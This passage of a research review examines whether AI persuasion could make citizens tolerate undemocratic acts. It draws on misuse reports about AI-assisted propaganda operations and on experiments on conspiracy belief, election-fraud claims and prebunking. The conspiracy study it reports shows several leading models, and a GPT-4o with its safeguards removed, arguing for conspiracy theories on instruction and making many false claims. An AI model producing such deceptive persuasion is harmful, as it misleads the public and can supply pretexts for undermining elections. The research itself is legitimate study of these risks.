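Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (activity that stays within one community on one platform) to Category Six. The scale measures how far an operation spreads but not how many people it persuades.

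| Country | What AI helped to produce | Rating and measured reach |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Batches of 50 posts praising a minister and attacking the opposition | One: no sign that it reached real people |
| Malaysia | A system for running about 1,000 fake accounts, a false news site and smears against an opposition politician | Two: no sign of spread to real communities |
| Iran | Plans and content for state propaganda institutions, in several languages | Three: friendly channels on several platforms carried it |
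| Central African Republic | Daily pro-government and pro-Russian radio material | Four: broadcast on FM and repeated by local news outlets |

Praise for an incumbent doesn't prove that the incumbent ordered it. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement in Kenya, where the person behind the praise also used the same method to advertise shops. A technology company in Istanbul sold the Malaysian system. One request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account, but Anthropic does not say that he knew about the request. The system's records showed millions of views and likes for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify these numbers.

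A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to write propaganda for a radio station founded by Russia's Wagner mercenary group. The operator also used Claude to help control the station's journalists by having it score their articles, recommend whom to dismiss, and draft contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president.

Anthropic says that most of the content it found attracted little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest real reach came through state media. A radio station already has listeners, who can hear a political argument without seeking one out. In such cases, AI mostly reduces the number of people needed to produce the programmes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* also suggests that writing is not the main obstacle to reaching people, since some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands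 of views while others from the same batch received almost none.

These reports probably miss some of the more capable operations. OpenAI and Anthropic can examine activity on their own services, but not what a government does with a model it has downloaded and runs itself. The companies also stopped some campaigns before they could build an audience, so low engagement partly reflects early detection. Neither company surveyed the people who saw or heard the material, so even the radio broadcasts are only evidence that it reached people, not that it persuaded them.

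## Which causes of tolerance AI persuasion can change

Conversations with AI can change factual beliefs, including beliefs that could serve as a pretext for an undemocratic act. They have had weaker effects on how people regard their opponents. Apparently no one has tested whether they can make people accept the act itself. A search of a large preprint archive found no experiment in which AI argued for an undemocratic act or for authoritarian rule, though a single search could easily miss a study published elsewhere.

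The closest result comes from *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that measures authoritarian leanings in language models' answers. A simple authoritarian instruction greatly strengthened those leanings in 15 of the 17 models tested. An incumbent would therefore probably have little trouble finding a model that would defend strong rule, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many people such a model would persuade.

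Ethics may partly explain the gap. A researcher who persuades participants to support cancelling an election risks leaving them with that view after the study. Researchers who study conspiracy theories face the same problem, and some correct the false claims before participants leave. A study of postponed elections could do the same.

### Belief in a pretext

The closest evidence on pretexts comes from research on conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory.

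The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The model raised average belief in a theory by 13.6 scale points when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between those effects could easily be due to chance. But very large changes were more common towards disbelief. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

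Later experiments used the ordinary GPT-4o, the same model with an instruction to argue only from accurate information, and four leading models from early 2026:

| Model told to promote the theory | Average change in belief (scale points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
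| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. An AI company can evidently build a model that resists this kind of use, but that protects the public only if campaigns can't use other models. The other three leading models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations.

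Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its effect by about two thirds. In 15% of those conversations, it did not really argue for the theory. In the rest it was still somewhat persuasive, because true statements can mislead when they lack context. For example, almost any large electoral roll includes some people who have died, but that doesn't mean anyone is voting in their place. Fact-checkers would have trouble with a campaign built on statements like that, because each one would be true.

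Participants did not seem to rate the model lower for making false claims. In the first experiment, they rated the model that promoted theories as no more biased than the one that argued against them. They also thought it made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political identification made no reliable difference.

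These participants resemble the part of an incumbent's audience that has heard a claim and doesn't know what to make of it. The experiments provide less evidence about people who have already decided. The claims also weren't linked to a party, whereas a president's supporters and opponents would both know the president had made the claim. Participants picked their own theories, from the Kennedy assassination to the moon landing, so the experiments didn't focus on election fraud.

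After the first experiment, a fresh model rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, and belief in them fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the ordinary GPT-4o argued for the idea, then fell to 10% after the correction.

The correction was tested under nearly ideal conditions. Participants received it immediately, they had just read that the AI might have lied to them, and the correcting model had a full record of what the other model had written. Nobody outside a real campaign would have that record. Because everyone who heard the case for a theory also received the correction, the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

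Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who would publicly post against it rose by 22 percentage points. When it argued for one, the share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite statistically significant, and did not detectably change with Gemini. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, so an AI campaign might create many doubters but lead few of them to speak up. Still, an incumbent who has cancelled an election may only need people to doubt privately whether they should object.

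None of these experiments measured whether the new belief changed what people would accept from a government. Craig and Gainous showed that a false message about fraud can increase support for postponing an election, but a person wrote that message. To test this pretext directly, researchers would need to have people talk with an AI about fraud and then ask them about postponing an election.

Convincing people of a false emergency is harder than convincing them of false claims of fraud, since they can often check for themselves whether there is an emergency. AI might have more success persuading them that a real emergency is not yet over, though the experiments on conspiracy theories did not test this.

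### Talking people out of fraud claims

AI has reduced belief in conspiracy theories in general more than belief that fraud decided the 2020 election. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known study. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds. Compared with people who discussed something unrelated, their belief fell by 16.8 scale points in one experiment and 12.3 in another. Among people whose theory concerned fraud in the 2020 election, it fell by 10.6. In the first experiment, the reduction had not measurably faded after two months.

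The exact figures need some caution because they predate a correction. In June 2026, *Science* warned readers about problems with the study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* lists inconsistent rules for screening participants and stray rows that a coding error had added to the public data. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and belief still falls by about 20% of its starting level. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

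*Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, tested the same kind of conversation on the 2020 election alone and found a much smaller effect. The 1,768 participants were Republicans who believed a claim of election fraud, and 87% of them had voted for Donald Trump in 2020. Before the 2024 election, GPT-4 Turbo discussed with each participant the evidence for the claim they believed. The main measure was participants' rating, from 0 to 100, of how likely it was that fraud had changed the 2020 outcome.

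In the first experiment, belief that fraud had decided the election ended 3.7 points lower among people who had gone through the evidence than among people who were told by a model, without evidence, that they were wrong. In the second, it ended 3.6 points lower than among people who had debated whether cats or dogs make better companions. The comparison groups finished at about 79 or 80 on the scale, so people who had gone through the evidence were still at about 76, and most of them still believed that fraud had probably decided the election.

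Neither experiment detectably changed affective polarization or whether people expected a fair count in 2024. A model could apparently make someone slightly less certain about the last election without making them trust the next one. An incumbent planning to dispute the next result cares mostly about what people expect of that count.

*Dialogues on Democracy* also reports in its abstract that the firmest believers changed the most. The supplementary analyses give this little support, because the advantage of a tailored conversation did not reliably depend on how strongly people believed at the start. People who give extreme answers also tend to give milder ones when asked again, even without persuasion.

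Belief in election fraud fell by 10.6 points in Costello and colleagues' 2024 study but by less than 4 in Hopkins and colleagues' study, although both used the same model. The wording of the question explains little of the difference. The 2024 study asked about each person's own claim, and when Hopkins and colleagues did that too, certainty fell by only 4.1 to 4.4 points. The source of the participants isn't a good explanation either. Hopkins and colleagues recruited through Lucid, a supplier whose respondents are relatively inattentive, but when Costello and colleagues repeated their experiment with Lucid, belief still fell by 11.0 points.

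A more likely reason is how much the belief mattered to people. In the 2024 study, the effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among those who said their theory was extremely important to how they saw the world. By late 2024, the claim that Trump had really won in 2020 was close to a test of loyalty among Republicans, and he was running again. Chance probably also contributed. The 10.6 figure comes from one of a dozen topics and has a margin of error from 5.5 to 15.7, while the range for the second experiment by Hopkins and colleagues is about 0.8 to 6.4. The ranges overlap slightly, so the real gap could be smaller than it looks.

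Beliefs about the 2020 election will change more if people spend long enough on the evidence. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) recruited 871 conservative Republicans in the last four days before the 2024 election for *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*. Half took about 24 lessons on subjects such as how officials track ballots, and earned money for correct answers about the content but not for changing their minds. The lessons rebutted false claims from both parties, including the Democratic claim that Trump's campaign had worked with Russia to alter vote counts in 2016. The other half took similar lessons on the three branches of government.

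The election lessons raised confidence in the 2020 result by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and expectations for 2024 by 8.5. Among people who initially distrusted the 2020 result, confidence in it rose by 15.2 points. Two weeks later, after Trump had won, the effect on confidence in 2020 was 3.4 points. This is weak evidence about AI, which served only as an optional tutor, but it shows that evidence can have larger effects than those in *Dialogues on Democracy*. However, few people would sit through 24 lessons on election administration without payment, and those who agreed to do it for about $9 may have been more open to new information than the average Republican.

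### Getting there first

Warning people before they meet a false claim avoids some of these difficulties. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written warnings on 5,432 registered voters in the twelve days before the 2024 election. The warnings covered either supposed voting by non-citizens or errors in voter rolls. Most participants discussed the material with a chatbot, and a tenth read it as an article. A comparison group got neutral material on subjects such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real news articles that contained the rumours.

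Both kinds of warning made people less confident in the rumours, and the effect remained when the researchers questioned 4,385 people again a week or two later. The warnings also weakened belief in related rumours they did not cover. They raised trust in the election more before the vote than after it. Linegar and colleagues think the election result may have hidden some of the benefit, since the winner's supporters become more trusting anyway.

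Articles reduced belief in the rumours about as well as the chatbot did, although so few people read articles that the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The chatbot may have raised trust in the election as a whole somewhat more. The result for articles is still encouraging because an election office can print an article, post it or send it to a newspaper, whereas hardly anyone responds to an invitation to talk to a political chatbot.

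AI has also reduced belief in conspiracy theories during a crisis. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the first assassination attempt on Trump in 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with an AI reduced such beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with an unrelated chat or a static fact sheet. After a second attempt two months later, people who had discussed the first one with the AI were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event.

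These studies suggest that AI can change a factual belief fairly easily while people are unsure, but much less easily once the belief has become part of belonging to a party. If so, the first few days after an incumbent invents a pretext matter more than the following months, both for the campaign promoting the pretext and for anyone trying to correct it. This is an inference, because no experiment has followed the same claim from its first appearance until a party adopted it.

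### How undemocratic the act seems

A campaign can also accept the facts and argue that the act is reasonable. Researchers have tested AI on a similar task in experiments on ordinary policies. Ten minutes of argument raised agreement with a policy by about 10 scale points, and opinions on an unfamiliar ballot measure changed more. A bill to enlarge a court might sound like another policy most people have never thought about.

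More blatant undemocratic acts are probably harder for AI to defend. People who read about a court plan were influenced less by their view of democracy than by who proposed the plan and why, and a fluent model can supply reasons. But Danes and Mexicans recognised fake ballots as cheating even when their own party was responsible. On this evidence, a court bill is probably among the easiest acts for AI to defend and a cancelled election among the hardest, with a short postponement in between.

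A campaign would also need to get people to discuss the court bill at length, because an assistant's passing remarks barely changed opinions in the eight-week experiment. That would be hard, since most people have other things to do.

No study has tested whether AI can change the democracy weight, δ. The nearest evidence comes from three experiments without AI, and in two of them, claims of election fraud did not measurably change support for democracy. Large majorities endorse democracy in polls, and an argument that democracy is overrated would have to overcome that support. AI would probably have more success offering a pretext for an undemocratic act, because a pretext lets people support the act and keep their principles.

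Researchers could not settle this from votes alone. They would also have to ask people how undemocratic the act seemed and how much that mattered to them. But people might call the act harmless to excuse a decision they made for other reasons.

### Opponents and fellow citizens

Changing a person's policy views does not necessarily make them more generous towards people who disagree. Argyle and colleagues found that AI-written arguments moved Americans' policy opinions but had weaker and inconsistent effects on democratic reciprocity, roughly the respect people grant their political opponents. In a June 2026 study, AI reduced polarization, but the effects mostly faded within a month. The discussions of the 2020 election in *Dialogues on Democracy* did not change affective polarization, though they were not meant to reduce it.

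All of this evidence comes from attempts to improve relations between the parties. Making people dislike the other party more could be easier, or there may be little room to increase dislike that is already strong. Even a successful campaign might do little to raise approval of undemocratic acts, which was only weakly related to animosity in the comparison of 25 treatments. It might help an incumbent more with winning votes.

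Expectations about opponents look like a more promising target for AI persuasion than dislike of them. Braley and colleagues made people less tolerant of undemocratic acts by correcting exaggerated beliefs about the other party's willingness to break democratic rules. Whether the opposition would pack a court is partly a question of fact, and AI has changed other factual beliefs in both directions, but none of the AI experiments described here measured beliefs about what opponents would do.

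Beliefs about fellow citizens are also factual, but the evidence on AI comes from campaigns that flooded comment sections, and no one surveyed the readers. A fairly simple experiment could fill this gap by showing people a discussion of a postponed election, with or without AI-written comments supporting the postponement, then asking how many others they think object and whether they would join a protest themselves.

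### Party loyalty, performance and elite conduct

The experiments did not test whether AI can change tolerance through party loyalty, government performance or the conduct of elites, so any claim about its effects through these causes is an inference.

Party loyalty has one of the strongest links to tolerance and looks like one of the hardest causes for AI to change. Chatbots moved opinions of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by only a few scale points. But an incumbent's campaign would be trying to keep supporters, which is easier than converting opponents. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, only about 13% of otherwise loyal voters deserted an undemocratic candidate of their own party, so a campaign would need to persuade only voters like these. They are probably less attached to the party and more willing to listen, so the average effect across all partisans may understate the effect on them.

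AI could also change how much voters think is at stake in policy, without changing their loyalty. If it convinces a wavering supporter that the opposition's tax plan would ruin them, they have a stronger reason to overlook the incumbent's court-packing. This is ordinary campaigning, which AI does reasonably well, and it doesn't have to mention courts, so it may be the least conspicuous way for AI to increase tolerance measured by vote choice. The same method could equally work for the opposition.

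AI should be more able to change people's beliefs about things they can't observe themselves, such as the national crime rate or who deserves credit for a fall in prices, than about performance they experience directly. Frederiksen's experiments suggest that more favorable beliefs about performance would make an undemocratic incumbent more popular overall, but wouldn't make people mind the undemocratic act any less.

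Persuading the public would affect elites only indirectly. It could change what legislators and officers expect, as public opinion seems to have done before South Korea's second impeachment vote, but it would not give a president control of an independent court. Large numbers of artificial messages in an incumbent's favour might push nervous legislators towards supporting the incumbent, if they mistook the messages for real opinion. But legislators can also consult polls, party workers and neighbours, and they might learn to ignore messages that anyone can generate by the thousand.

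### Separate effects don't multiply into a forecast

Multiplying these results together could produce a prediction that looks precise but is badly wrong. For example, a forecaster might multiply the effect of AI on belief in fraud by the effect of that belief on support for a delay, and then by the share of voters a campaign could reach.

Multiplying average effects can give the wrong answer because it ignores whether the people whose beliefs change are the ones whose support depends on those beliefs. Suppose AI raises belief in a fraud claim by 20 points among half of voters and has no effect on the rest, for an average of 10. Suppose also that each point of belief adds one point of support for a delay among half of voters and none among the rest, for an average of 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives a 5-point rise in support, but the true rise is 10 points if the two halves are the same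 people and zero if they are different people. They could easily be different people, for example if those who most readily believe the president already support everything he does.

The studies also measured different outcomes in different people. Participants in the conspiracy experiments were unsure about their theory and had agreed to discuss it. No opponents answered the AI's arguments, and the researchers measured the effects within minutes. Approval, vote choice and protest don't change together, so an effect on one can't be used to estimate an effect on another. Only an experiment that measures every step in the same people can show how much AI persuasion changes tolerance.

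The table summarizes the evidence for each cause. "Close" means researchers have tested AI on something similar but have not measured tolerance of an undemocratic act.

| Cause of tolerance | Strength of its link to tolerance | AI evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a factual pretext | Moderate: a false fraud message raised support for a delay | Close: AI raised and lowered belief in conspiracy theories, but changed partisans' views of 2020 only slightly | Whether a belief that AI creates makes people accept an act |
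| Seeing the act as reasonable | Moderate to strong, depending on how blatant the act is | Close: AI changes opinions on ordinary policies | AI arguing for a court bill or a postponement |
| Low democracy weight (δ) | Strong in the voting model, but hard to measure separately | None found | Whether any argument lowers it, and for how long |
| Expecting opponents to break the rules | Moderate: corrections lower tolerance for a short time | None found | Whether AI can raise the fear further, and whether that raises tolerance |
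| Dislike of opponents | Weak for approval, stronger for vote choice | Close: weak, inconsistent or short-lived effects | Attempts to increase dislike |
| Thinking that others accept the act | Plausible in theory, with little direct evidence | None on beliefs, though AI campaigns have imitated majorities | What readers conclude about majority opinion, and whether they stay home |
| Party loyalty and policy stakes | Strong for vote choice | Close: small effects on famous candidates, larger ones on policies | Whether AI keeps supporters after an undemocratic act |
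| Government performance | Strong for support in general, with no sign that it softens the penalty | None found | Whether AI can change beliefs about performance against people's own experience |
| Conduct of elites and courts | Strong in the case histories | None found | Whether AI-made messages change what legislators and officers expect |
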